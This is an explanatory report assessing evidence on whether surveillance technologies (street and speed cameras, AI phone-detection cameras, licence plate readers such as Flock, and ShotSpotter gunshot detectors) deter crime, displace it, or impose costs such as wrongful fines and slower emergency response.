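The Fortaleza estimates are too imprecise to rule out substantial displacement. One hour of a roadblock reduced violent crime in its own hexagon by about 21%. Carvalho and Guerra describe the spillover as small because crime fell by only 0.3% in a typical neighbouring hexagon. But about 17 hexagons lie within a kilometre, and together these falls equal about 5% of one hexagon's crime, if crime was equally common in all of them. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that total from a 26% fall to a 15% rise. At the upper end, around 70% of the prevented crime would have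 moved nearby. When the researchers extended the distance to 1.5 kilometres, the interval became wide enough to include complete displacement.

The earlier example with a WDQ of −0.4 has the same problem. If crimes occur independently and at random, the interval for the 20 extra crimes in the buffer runs from about 35 fewer to 75 more, so the data are compatible with both substantial diffusion and the displacement of all 50 crimes. But the fall in the target area is statistically significant, so an evaluator could truthfully report that crime fell significantly with no significant displacement, and a reader would probably conclude that none had occurred.

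A bigger buffer often makes displacement harder to detect. Twenty extra crimes are a 7% rise in a buffer with 300 crimes but less than 1% in one with 3,000, where ordinary fluctuations would hide them. But a narrow buffer misses offenders who travel further. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* gives the example of trouble in a park, which may move to another park several blocks away rather than to the surrounding houses. It recommends measuring both places, and perhaps trying buffers of different sizes. This requires guessing in advance where offenders might go.

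Some displaced crime would not appear in any buffer area. Offenders may move to a district whose police do not share data, or switch to crimes that victims seldom report. A street thief who takes up internet fraud may have victims hundreds of miles away, and no evaluator would connect their losses to a street camera. Most evaluations also follow crime for less than two years, so they may miss offenders who take longer to learn a new kind of offence.

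Complete displacement still seems unlikely, because offenders face real difficulties when they move and the camera studies found diffusion, where crime also falls nearby, more often than displacement. But many of these tests could easily have missed the movement of a fifth or a third of the prevented crime. To judge what its cameras achieved, a city therefore needs to know how much displacement the data can rule out.

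### Displacement into the Arizona desert

Displacement can lead to deaths if people switch to something more dangerous. Surveillance may have pushed people trying to cross the US-Mexico border without authorisation onto deadlier routes. They are not bystanders in the sense used here, since the authorities are looking for them, but any resulting deaths would still be a harm of surveillance.

In the mid-1990s, most unauthorised crossings took place around San Diego and El Paso. The US Border Patrol then adopted a policy called "prevention by deterrence". Jones explains in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis* that this policy created what researchers call a funnel effect. Migrants tried to cross in more dangerous regions, particularly Arizona, and more of them died. According to The Intercept (2023), researchers estimate that at least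 10,000 people died trying to cross the border over about 25 years, and most think the true number is considerably higher.

Surveillance can deter people from attempting a crossing and still increase deaths. If 100,000 people attempt a crossing and one in 1,000 dies, 100 people die. If surveillance halves the number of attempts but pushes the remaining people onto routes where three in 1,000 die, 150 people die.

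*Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary "Funnel Effect" on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) examined whether surveillance towers had added to the funnel effect. The researchers modelled how much energy a person would use to walk through different parts of a busy corridor in southern Arizona, then compared the results with changes in border infrastructure and with where human remains had been found. The locations of surveillance technology, migrants' routes and recovered remains were significantly correlated. The researchers concluded that the towers had shifted routes into more remote terrain, where walking is more physically demanding. Chambers's maps also show more bodies in remote areas outside the towers' range, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*.

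The explanation is plausible, because a person who sees a tower or hears about it from a guide has a reason to walk around it. But a correlation within one corridor cannot establish that towers caused the shift. The Border Patrol may have built them along routes that migrants were already using, or migrants may have changed routes for other reasons. The location of remains is also an imperfect record of deaths, because discoveries depend on where people search. A body in the desert may lie undiscovered for years, so some of the remains found after a tower went up could belong to people who died before it was built.

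Other enforcement could also explain the deaths. The funnel effect began before the towers, and *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* reports a substantial increase in migrant deaths in southern Arizona after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which led to new border walls. Walls can divert people just as towers can, and both expanded in the same region. Jones adds that deaths stayed high even as fewer migrants entered, and attributes this to changes in how people crossed. This is consistent with surveillance making each journey more dangerous, but walls and patrols could have had the same effect. The research therefore gives good reason to suspect that the towers contributed to deaths, but it does not show how many.

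## Do roadside cameras deter bad driving and car theft?

Commuters who speed usually have to take the same road even if it has cameras, whereas a pickpocket can move from a platform with cameras to a street without them. Authorities use roadside cameras in two main ways. An enforcement camera records an offence, such as speeding, and the vehicle's registered owner then gets a fine almost automatically. A licence plate reader only alerts police that a particular car has passed, and officers still have to find the car and its driver. An enforcement camera therefore makes punishment nearly certain for anyone who offends in front of it, while a plate reader may barely change a thief's risk of being caught.

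### Speed cameras

New South Wales, Australia, has used fixed speed cameras since 1997. *NSW Automated Enforcement Camera Programs* (2024), a review by the state transport department, Transport for NSW, compares crashes at camera sites in the five years before installation with those from 2018 to 2022. The table covers crashes that killed or injured someone. Its last column shows the fall at camera sites relative to the whole state, calculated the same way as the relative effect size for street cameras.

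| Type of camera | At camera sites | Across the state | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | −56% | −28% | −39% |
| Red light and speed | −59% | −38% | −34% |
| Average speed (heavy vehicles only) | −43% | −33% | −15% |

These differences are large, but the cameras probably did not cause all of them. The state puts fixed cameras at places with a high crash risk, so some sites would have improved anyway through regression to the mean. Using five years of earlier data only partly corrects for this. Half of the fixed cameras also date from 2003 or before, so other changes since then, such as safer road layouts at the same sites, may explain part of the differences.

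The fines are better evidence of deterrence. At a typical fixed camera, monthly speeding fines fell from 1,230 in the first month to 603 after six months and 267 after three years. Roads and vehicles change too slowly to have halved speeding at a camera within six months, so drivers had presumably learned that it was there.

Many drivers may slow down only for the camera. In 2022, more than 99% of vehicles passing fixed cameras complied with the speed limit, according to Transport for NSW. But at survey sites around the state, 23% of light vehicles were speeding in 60 km/h zones and 43% in 50 km/h zones. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the department calculates compliance at cameras from fines, while the surveys count everyone over the limit. Even so, the gap is too wide to conclude that fixed cameras have made drivers careful everywhere.

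Sudden braking near a camera could also cause crashes. The review counted crashes within 500 metres of a fixed speed camera, which should include most of these. For red-light cameras, it counted only crashes within 10 metres of the intersection, so it would miss a rear-end collision further back in the queue.

The number of fines can be a misleading measure of how well mobile cameras deter speeding. New South Wales moves its mobile cameras among 1,166 locations to deter speeding across the whole road network. It removed the advance warning signs in November 2020 and brought them back in January 2023. According to CarAdvice's *NSW speed cameras catching drivers not paying attention, as warning signs reintroduced*, the cameras detected one vehicle in 311 speeding in May and June 2022, and one in 1,663 in the same months after the signs returned. Much of this 81% fall probably came from drivers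 who braked when they saw the sign.

Speeding elsewhere may have been lower without the signs, since drivers who can't tell where the next camera is have a reason to keep to the limit all the time. In six of the nine speed zones that Transport for NSW surveys, the share of light vehicles over the limit reached a record low in 2021 or 2022. However, the state also increased the hours of enforcement and started checking both directions of traffic in July 2021. Speeding in 100 km/h zones then rose from 30% to 41% the following year. The surveys are therefore only modest evidence that unmarked cameras reduce speeding.

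Average-speed cameras deal with braking more directly because they time a vehicle between two points, so a driver who slows down at the first camera and then speeds up still gets a fine. New South Wales had used them only for heavy vehicles but has been trying them on light vehicles too. On a 16-kilometre stretch of the Hume Highway, the share of light vehicles caught speeding fell from one in 138 in May to one in 214 in July, according to the NSW Government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved*. Two months of data without a control road prove little, but the improvement applies to the whole stretch and not just to the area around a camera.

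### Cameras that detect phone use

Speeding is easy to measure without AI, but detecting a phone in a driver's hand is harder. New South Wales introduced AI cameras for this in December 2019. Several cameras with an infrared flash photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle. According to the motoring organisation NRMA, software then excludes images without a likely offence. Authorised staff review the rest before the state issues a fine, which is A$423 according to the Parkes Champion-Post.

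During a pilot in the first half of 2019, the cameras detected one driver in 82 using a phone illegally. The state sent warning letters for three months, then began issuing fines in March 2020. According to Transport for NSW, one vehicle in 449 led to a fine in 2020, one in 514 in 2021 and one in 581 in 2022. Shepparton News reported that the rate had fallen to one in 1,200 by 2025.

In *World First Bidirectional Enforcement in New South Wales* (2026), Acusensus, the company behind the cameras, reports a 93% reduction in illegal phone use. The figure matches a comparison of 2025 with the pilot, but the pilot counted detections and the later figures count fines. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because not every detection led to a fine, rather than because fewer drivers used their phones. The rate of fines fell by about 63% between 2020 and 2025.

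Deterrence probably caused much of that fall, but there is no control area for comparison. Newer cars may also have contributed by making it easier to use a phone without holding it. The cameras also moved around, so a change in the mix of roads could alter the rate even if drivers behaved the same. Some people may put their phones down only where they expect a camera.

Police officers, who also catch drivers away from the cameras, issued about 1,030 phone fines a month from March to December 2020 and about 1,100 a month in 2022. Phone use away from the cameras may therefore have fallen less than the camera figures suggest, although the number of police fines also depends on how hard officers look for phone use.

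When South Australia's cameras began operating in June 2024, they detected around 1,300 drivers a day using hand-held phones. For the first three months the police only sent letters, and detections fell by 74% to about 350 a day. After six months of fines, detections had fallen by 86% in total, to about 180 a day, according to the South Australian Government. A general decline in hand-held phone use is very unlikely to explain such a rapid drop.

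However, these figures came from a few fixed locations. South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024) mentions five sites, all in metropolitan areas, so regular commuters could soon learn where to put their phones down. Even so, the police later called the number of repeat offenders "disappointing".

Whether phone cameras prevent crashes is even less certain. Transport for NSW recorded 116 crashes from 2017 to 2021 that involved a hand-held phone and caused casualties, or about 23 a year. It says the true number is higher because phone use is hard to prove after a crash. Halving the recorded number would prevent only about 12 crashes a year, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from chance without several years of data.

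### Wrong fines

Most drivers these cameras photograph are bystanders. The NRMA says the programme makes 135 million vehicle checks a year. At one fine per 1,200 checks, the state would issue about 112,500 phone fines a year.

With so few offenders, even accurate software would flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one in every 200 drivers who weren't using a phone, it would produce about 675,000 false alerts a year, six times the number of fines. Human reviewers would have to reject nearly all of these alerts. If they approved 1% by mistake, 6,750 people would be wrongly fined.

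Carsales describes a driver in New South Wales who was fined for holding a phone on the Hume Highway when he was holding a sunglasses case. The camera's software flagged the image, and human reviewers evidently missed the error. Drivers can view the images online and ask for a review, but this leaves innocent drivers to get mistakes corrected, and some will probably pay without looking. One case can't show how common such errors are. The state could measure this by having independent reviewers check a random sample of fines, including uncontested ones.

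South Australia also requires a person to check every detected incident before issuing a fine, according to Think! Road Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. WhichCar reports that Transport for NSW has proposed removing the human check and issuing fines automatically. Without that check, all 675,000 false alerts in the example above would become fines unless the software became far more accurate.

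A correct fine can also fail as a deterrent if the driver didn't know about the offence. Cameras in New South Wales began enforcing seatbelt laws in July 2024, and in 88% of the resulting infringements the occupants were wearing a belt, but incorrectly, according to figures cited by the NRMA. Many of them may have thought they were obeying the law, in which case a higher risk of being caught could not have influenced them until they learned the rule.

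### Plate readers on patrol cars

A plate reader can help police to catch a car thief only if several things go right. The stolen car must pass a reader, the owner must have reported the theft by then, the software must read the plate correctly, and an officer must be free to respond. If these have probabilities of 50%, 60%, 90% and 40%, the chance of catching the thief this way is 10.8%. Perfect software would raise it only to 12%. (Misreads matter more to bystanders, since they can lead officers to stop the wrong driver.)

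The best early experiments tested licence plate readers mounted on patrol cars. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Lum and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 hot spots in two neighbouring jurisdictions to receive patrols with plate readers. They detected no effect on car theft. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention programmes, rates such patrols "ineffective" because they had no significant effect on crime in general, car-related crime or car theft.

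Plate readers may still be able to deter crime. *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* points out that offenders must notice a greater risk before it can influence them. A police car with a reader looks much like any other police car, and offenders may not hear about a few extra arrests in a small area.

*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) compared police officers in Mesa who used plate readers with officers who checked plates by hand. The readers let officers check eight times as many plates and led to more arrests and recovered cars. But car theft did not fall, so the readers helped police catch offenders without detectably deterring theft.

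A later analysis by Koper, Taylor and Woods found that car theft fell in the weeks after patrols with manual checks, but not after patrols with readers, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Drug crime fell on the routes with readers and rose by a similar amount on those without. The Reason Foundation suggests that drug crime may have moved between routes. Chance could also produce one or two such results, because there were several types of crime and several periods to compare. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to expect a patrol with a reader to deter more crime than one without.

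Plate readers may still help detectives after a crime, but usually in a small share of cases. Piza cites research on a large agency whose investigators documented using plate readers in 5% to 7% of eligible cases. The readers helped clear about 19% of those, or around 1% of all eligible cases.

### Flock's fixed cameras

Police now mostly buy fixed license plate readers, which record the plates of passing cars all day. The largest debate is about Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose readers operate in more than 6,000 American communities. Fixed readers could deter more than patrol cars do, because residents and thieves have more time to notice them.

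Early evaluations of fixed networks were inconclusive. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police solved more car thefts and robberies in areas with many readers, but the Reason Foundation reports that the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers allowed for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car theft and property crime fell after the city expanded its network, but another crime-fighting programme began the same month.

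In 2026, the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams published a working paper on 216 police agencies that had installed Flock cameras. Flock supplied the month in which each agency activated its first camera, and the researchers matched these dates with monthly FBI crime data. They compared the change in crime at each agency with the change at agencies serving populations of similar size that had no Flock cameras or had not installed them yet. West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, gives the number of agencies without cameras as 3,108, but Mourtgos and Adams gave it as 1,800 in an article for City Journal. Only 168 of the 216 agencies with cameras had data from both before and after installation. The median agency had six cameras after a month and 23 after a year.

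The paper's main estimates for the year after installation were:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | −11% |
| Ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crime | −5.2% |
| Vehicle thefts cleared by arrest | +15.9% |
| Median time to recovery, among recovered vehicles | −0.28 days |

In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams argue that the fall in theft lasted through the year, which suggests that the cameras, rather than the publicity around them, caused it. They add that other property crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime or reporting is a less likely explanation.

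West, a researcher at the Institute for Justice, disputes that the cameras caused the fall. The institute is a libertarian law firm that campaigns for limits on plate readers, but the objection rests on the paper's own figures. Compared with agencies without cameras, agencies that adopted them already had significantly fewer thefts than expected in each of the four months before installation. Their arrest rates had also begun to rise three months before installation. The two groups therefore did not follow the parallel trends before installation that the difference-in-differences method assumes.

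Mourtgos and Adams concede part of this, writing that the early rise in arrests "prevents precise attribution to the cameras". They offer four possible explanations: preparatory work, wrong installation dates, pilot cameras, or a wider campaign against car theft that included buying the cameras. The first three would mean that the cameras' effect started before the recorded date. If the fourth is right, extra police work may have caused some or all of the change. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct. In City Journal they discuss the early rise in arrests but not the early fall in thefts.

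The early rise in the clearance rate may partly reflect the early fall in thefts. The clearance rate is the number of arrests divided by the number of thefts, so it rises when thefts fall, even if police make no more arrests. In a place with 1,000 thefts and the 2023 national clearance rate of 8.2%, police make 82 arrests. If thefts fall by 11% and the clearance rate rises by 15.9%, police make about 85 arrests for 890 thefts, which is three more arrests than before.

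The 11% estimate also depends on giving more weight to agencies that had more theft to begin with. If every agency counts equally, or in proportion to its population, the paper finds no significant change in thefts, as West told the magazine Reason. Weighting by theft is reasonable for estimating how many fewer cars were stolen overall, but the result is weak evidence of the effect in a typical town.

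Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) interprets the same pattern as good news, because the cameras "appear to help most where the problem is worst". But regression to the mean would also produce this pattern if cities bought cameras after unusually large waves of car theft. That is plausible because, during the study period, a social media trend led to a wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts that rose and fell at different times in different places.

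The estimate of 5.2% is more credible, because the ratio of vehicle theft to other property crime had moved similarly in both groups before installation. West grants this. Dividing by other property crime removes changes that affect all such crime equally, such as any during the pandemic, but not the effects of a police campaign against car theft or the end of a local wave of Kia thefts. The ratio also understates the benefit if plate readers deter burglars who drive to their targets. A modest reduction in car theft therefore seems plausible, but the study does not establish one.

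Flock Safety says it did not fund the research or shape its results. It acknowledges that arrests were already rising but does not mention the earlier fall in thefts. Neither the company nor the researchers appear to have published an answer to West's critique. A convincing answer would compare agencies that adopted the cameras with agencies that had a similar surge in car theft and a similar police response but no cameras.

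### Certain fines and uncertain arrests

The contrast between the two kinds of camera fits the idea that people are deterred when punishment is likely. A driver who holds a phone in front of a working camera will very probably get a fine. A car thief in the example above faces an 8.2% risk of arrest without plate readers and about 9.5% with them. If thieves knew these risks exactly, the cameras would deter only those whose highest acceptable risk falls between the two figures. For a larger effect, thieves would have to overestimate how much the cameras raise their risk of arrest.

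In South Australia, detections fell by 74% while drivers who were caught received letters but no penalty. This fits Nagin's view that deterrence comes mostly from the risk of being caught rather than from the punishment. But drivers knew that fines were coming, so the letters may have deterred them by warning of future punishment.

The contrast is still not a clean test of how certainty of punishment affects deterrence, because a stolen car is worth far more to a thief than answering a message is to a driver. If a driver values answering a message at $5 and faces a $423 fine, then ignoring other costs, the driver should put the phone down when the risk of a fine exceeds about 1.2%. A thief who values a car at $3,000, would pay $10,000 to avoid the penalty and expects half of all arrests to lead to that penalty will accept a risk of arrest of up to 60%. Quite unreliable cameras could therefore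 deter the driver, while even doubling the chance of arrest from 8% to 16% would not deter the thief.

Adding cameras cannot make car theft as easy to punish as speeding. Automatic speeding fines work because the plate identifies an owner, who has to pay or name the driver. A stolen car's plate identifies the victim, so the thief has little to fear from the camera unless an officer stops the car.

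## Do gunshot detectors reduce shootings, and do they delay other emergency calls?

Like a plate reader, a gunshot detector can lead to an arrest only if an officer reaches the offender in time. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, whose maker renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023. The company says more than 180 American cities use it. In 2018 a subscription cost $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year, which put Chicago's annual bill at roughly $9 million to $12 million. Each alert also takes up time that officers could otherwise spend on other work.

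### From gunshot to dispatch

ShotSpotter mounts about 20 microphones per square mile on streetlights and buildings. A gun's muzzle blast reaches the nearest microphones first. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), by Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, who worked for the company, explains how the differences in arrival time reveal where the gun was. If microphone A picks up the blast half a second before microphone B, and sound travels at about 340 metres per second, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A than to B. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the gun was where the curves cross. This works best if the sound travels in a straight line to every microphone. In a city, buildings block and reflect sound, which can make the estimate less accurate.

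Machine-learning software then classifies the sound (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024, draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*). If it might be gunfire, a reviewer at the company listens to the recording and either rejects it or confirms it and notes the number of shots. Confirmed alerts go to the police. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company guarantees an average of less than 60 seconds from detection to alert. The company added human review in 2011, so older studies tested a different system.

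In Chicago, alerts went to a police crime centre, which passed them to the city's 911 dispatchers. The dispatchers gave the alerts the same priority as calls about an immediate threat to life. Officers then had to search within 25 metres of the location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

### Why a faster response might deter

Police can't respond to gunfire they don't know about. The economists Carr and Doleac found that only 12% of the gunfire that sensors detected in Washington and Oakland led to a 911 call about gunshots. The share for real gunfire may be higher, because they counted every detection as real. In two Virginia cities that used another company's system, 18% and 24% of alerts had a matching 911 call. Among alerts where police found physical evidence of a shot, the shares were 39% and 43%.

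If sensors report gunfire that would otherwise go unreported and police arrive sooner, people who fire guns should face a higher risk of capture, but that risk starts very low. Suppose police learn of 12% of gunfire and catch the shooter in 2% of those cases. Someone who fires a gun then has a 0.24% chance of being caught. If police learned of all gunfire and caught shooters at the same rate, the chance would be 2%. That is about eight times as high, but it would not deter anyone willing to accept a 5% risk.

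Piza and colleagues point out that the microphones are small and inconspicuous, so the sight of them probably deters nobody. Any deterrence would have to come from police reliably turning up after gunfire.

### Kansas City and Chicago

Piza and colleagues evaluated ShotSpotter in two cities. Kansas City, Missouri, has had sensors across 3.5 square miles since September 2012. Chicago started with about 3 square miles that month and expanded to 137 square miles in 2017 and 2018.

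The researchers first used GPS records to time patrol cars from the moment they came within 500 metres of the scene. For gunfire without a known victim, cars in Kansas City took an average of 267 seconds to arrive when responding to an alert and 391 seconds when responding to a 911 call. In Chicago the difference was 10 seconds. These figures mostly show how quickly officers found the right spot, since they leave out any time saved by an alert coming in before a 911 call. Officers also stopped closer to the reported location after an alert, by about 19 metres in Kansas City and 5 metres in Chicago.

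To estimate the effect on crime, the researchers built what is known as a synthetic control area. They divided Kansas City into 33,848 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, of which 1,597 were within range of the sensors. They then gave each of the other segments a weight, so that the weighted total matched the covered area's earlier crime, arrests, poverty and other characteristics. The estimated effect is

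effect = (crimes in covered segments) − (sum of weight × crimes in each other segment)

Suppose a covered street had 10 shootings before installation, and two other streets had 4 and 8. Weighting the other streets by 0.5 and 1 gives 2 + 8 = 10, matching the covered street's total. If they later have 6 and 7 shootings, the weighted total is still 10. If the covered street has 9 shootings in that later period, the sensors prevented an estimated one shooting. Matching on earlier crime also reduces regression to the mean.

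The results for Kansas City up to the end of 2019 were:

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | +30% | +7% to +59% |
| Guns recovered | +11% | 0% to +24% |
| 911 calls about gunfire | −22% | −29% to −14% |
| Fatal shootings | −1% | −26% to +31% |
| Non-fatal shootings | −1% | −24% to +15% |
| Gun assaults and robberies | −1% | −10% to +8% |

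Crimes with confirmed victims therefore hardly changed. The intervals for shootings are wide enough to include a useful reduction, but also a substantial increase.

Residents may stop phoning about gunfire if they expect the sensors to alert the police, so the fall in calls may not reflect deterrence. In St. Louis, calls about gunfire fell by around 30% in areas with sensors, while violent crime did not change significantly. In Detroit, calls fell by 47% at first but returned to their earlier level after about a year, according to the researchers Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee in The Conversation (2026).

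Piza and colleagues found no significant increase in the share of fatal or non-fatal shootings that police cleared in either city, despite the extra ballistic evidence, such as cartridge casings that can link a gun to other crimes. In Kansas City, police were also no more likely to collect ballistic evidence from shootings with victims, so the extra evidence probably came mostly from gunfire that hit nobody.

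For Chicago, the original report estimated that each stage of the installation led to about 16 more fatal shootings and 78 more non-fatal ones than in the synthetic control area. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis by much the same team, compared whole police districts that had sensors with districts that did not yet have them, using a method designed for systems installed in stages. It found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crime, though police recovered 11% more guns. The apparent increase in shootings seems to depend on the method, and neither analysis found a reduction.

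Most other evaluations also found no reduction in gun crimes with confirmed victims, but two found large declines. Gun assaults fell by 46% in Cincinnati, and violent gun crime fell by about 24% in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The criminologist Dennis Mares wrote the first study and co-wrote the second. Some police departments may make better use of the alerts than others. The control areas may also have differed from the covered areas in ways that affected the results, since Connealy and colleagues note that the Kansas City study was almost the only earlier one to choose its control area by statistical matching.

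### Does Detroit agree?

Detroit installed ShotSpotter in some neighbourhoods in March 2021 and in others in October 2022. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues used the later neighbourhoods as a control area for the earlier ones. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and non-violent crime rose by 8.5%. Clearance rates did not significantly change for any type of crime.

The researchers conclude that the system reduces violent crime, but the evidence is weak. Neither the fall in violent crime nor the rise in other crime reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so a reader who accepts the fall should also take the rise seriously. The 6.5% fall is also hard to explain through gunfire alone. If a fifth of violent crimes involved gunfire, the sensors would have had to prevent about a third of those. Extra patrols might have deterred other violence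 too.

The Detroit results on solving crimes therefore match those from Kansas City and Chicago. They also tentatively suggest a small benefit in preventing crimes, and the intervals for Kansas City are wide enough to include such a benefit.

Wong and Ramjee, from a separate team, obtained police records of 5,853 alerts from the first neighbourhoods. Police recovered a gun after 798 of them (13.6%) and made an arrest after two, though the records may not include arrests made weeks later. After the system had expanded, Detroit's police chief credited it with 256 arrests in 2025 at one meeting and 78 at another. Neither figure shows that the system deterred shootings.

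### Longer waits for other callers

Detectors that report more gunfire also create more work for police. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that alerts without a 911 call led to 2.3 extra deployments a day in the pilot area in Durham, North Carolina. Chicago had about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day.

The Chicago system reached 12 of the city's 22 police districts at different times, beginning in early 2017. This allowed Topper and Ferrazares (2026) to compare changes in 911 response between districts that had sensors and districts that did not have them yet or never got them. In the published version of their paper, they found that for calls unrelated to gunfire:

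- dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer
- officers arrived 13% later
- the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

The 2024 draft had almost the same results, with a 23% delay before dispatch. It estimated delays of about one minute before dispatch and two minutes before arrival for the calls the city treats as most urgent.

Other calls are delayed because a dispatcher normally has to find a free officer in the caller's own district, and an officer checking an alert cannot take the next call. Each alert occupied an average of about three officers for 20 minutes, which adds up to roughly 75 hours of police work a day across the city, or about six hours per district.

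Six hours can delay other calls this much because waiting times rise quickly when officers are already busy. In a simple model with one officer who handles calls in turn, the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the officer is busy. Increasing u from 80% to 83% raises this ratio from 4 to about 4.9, so callers wait 22% longer. Alerts may also come at the same times as other emergencies.

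Topper and Ferrazares found larger delays on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts caused the delays. This matters because Chicago opened its new crime centres at about the same time, which could also have changed how police worked. The estimate for arrivals is less certain than the one for dispatch because about 45% of arrival times were missing from the records.

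Durham gave alerts the same priority as household alarms, and the alerts increased the city's deployments at that priority by only about 2%. A city can therefore probably limit the delays by giving alerts a lower priority, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the system for. In Detroit, Davis and colleagues found no significant change in travel times, but a similar delay could still have occurred there because travel time excludes the wait for a free officer.

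Gunshot detectors make other emergency callers wait longer, but they might help shooting victims survive. The University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings near the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter sensors. It estimated that the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower with the sensors, which would mean about 85 lives saved in a year with 2,124 shootings. However, the Crime Lab published this estimate in a newspaper article and put the probability of such a benefit at only about three in four. A study in Camden, New Jersey, found that police and ambulances responded faster after an alert but found no significant difference in deaths.

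Delays can harm other patients too. In Chicago, police took nearly a minute longer to set off for medical emergencies, and ambulance crews may have to wait for police at a dangerous scene. Nobody appears to have estimated how many deaths these delays cause, so the net effect on deaths is unknown.

### After Chicago switched off its sensors

Chicago ended its gunshot detection contract in September 2024. Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned against the system, calling it unreliable and citing its role in the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo. Several other cities, including Houston and San Antonio, have also ended their contracts or said they will not renew them. New York signed a three-year renewal for about $21.8 million.

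In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that, in places that lost their sensors, police reached the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster after the shutdown. Those places also had 32.1% fewer homicides in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, criticized the analysis in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. SoundThinking has an interest in the outcome, but some of his objections are valid. The 4.2-minute figure comes from comparing roughly March to August with October to March, and police may respond faster in winter because there is less crime. Response times also improved by about two minutes in places that had never had sensors. The UChicago Justice Project gives a second comparison, which removes the seasonal difference by using the same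 months of each year.

| Comparison | Improvement where sensors were removed | Improvement elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after shutdown | 4.22 minutes | 2.04 minutes | 2.18 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Clark claims that a proper year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. The project's figures contradict this, but they show an improvement of just over a minute rather than four. That improvement is roughly the same size as the delay Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived.

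The shutdown may still not have caused all of it. Violent crime fell by 11.3% in the places that lost sensors, and fewer emergencies would have left more officers free even without the shutdown. SoundThinking's monthly figures also show that in June 2024 police took 1.8 minutes longer in places with sensors than elsewhere, but the gap had disappeared by July, two months before the shutdown. The project gives no margin of error for its estimates. It has published its data and code, so other researchers could check the result with a more careful analysis.

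Clark also objects that the project left out calls about gunshots. This is reasonable for testing whether other callers got help sooner, and Topper and Ferrazares also report results for calls unrelated to gunfire. But it means that the analysis cannot show whether gunshot victims waited longer. Clark argues that some victims now get no response at all, because fewer than 20% of gunfire incidents in Chicago lead to a 911 call. That figure covers all gunfire, most of which hits nobody. In Durham, people called 911 about 50 of the 52 shootings in which someone was wounded or killed, while ShotSpotter detected 26. Cases in which someone is wounded and nobody calls 911 are therefore probably rare, although an earlier alert could still save some lives.

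The homicide figures are much weaker evidence. Homicide was falling across the United States, and Detroit, which kept its sensors, had its lowest number of homicides in 60 years in 2025. Chicago was also investing in violence prevention and sending police to crime hotspots. The project does not give the change in homicides for places that never had sensors, so readers cannot make even a simple difference-in-differences comparison. If homicides would have fallen by 37% with the sensors still on, a fall of 32% would mean that the shutdown had led to more deaths. The figures are evidence against predictions that violence would surge, but they cannot show that the shutdown was harmless.

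City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* also criticises the analysis, but accepts that Chicago may have lacked the staff to use the system well. This reading of the evidence seems fair. The case for the shutdown rests mainly on the study of the sensors' introduction, and much less on evidence from after their removal.

### Alerts that lead nowhere

The MacArthur Justice Center counted about 40,000 police deployments to ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago over 21 months that found no evidence of a crime, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). That is about 63 a day. ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day over a longer period, so most alerts probably turned up no evidence of a crime.

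SoundThinking, however, claims that its system was 97% accurate across all customers from 2019 to 2021, with false positives at about 0.5%. Both claims can be true only if nearly all the alerts where police found nothing were for real gunfire that left no evidence. Some surely were, because a shooter can leave within seconds and a revolver does not eject its casings. But officers who find nothing usually can't tell whether the sound was gunfire or a firework.

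Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has independently tested ShotSpotter's 97% figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* is not an independent test, because ShotSpotter commissioned it.

Other evidence suggests that false alerts can be common, though much of it concerns different systems. In a partly randomised experiment in Philadelphia, police attached another company's sensors to cameras at 17 sites and used 17 similar sites as controls. Police responses to gunfire rose by 259% around the sensors, with no significant increase in confirmed gun crimes. In an early study in St. Louis, about 2% of alerts led to ballistic evidence, compared with 17% of 911 calls about gunfire, but this was before ShotSpotter introduced human review.

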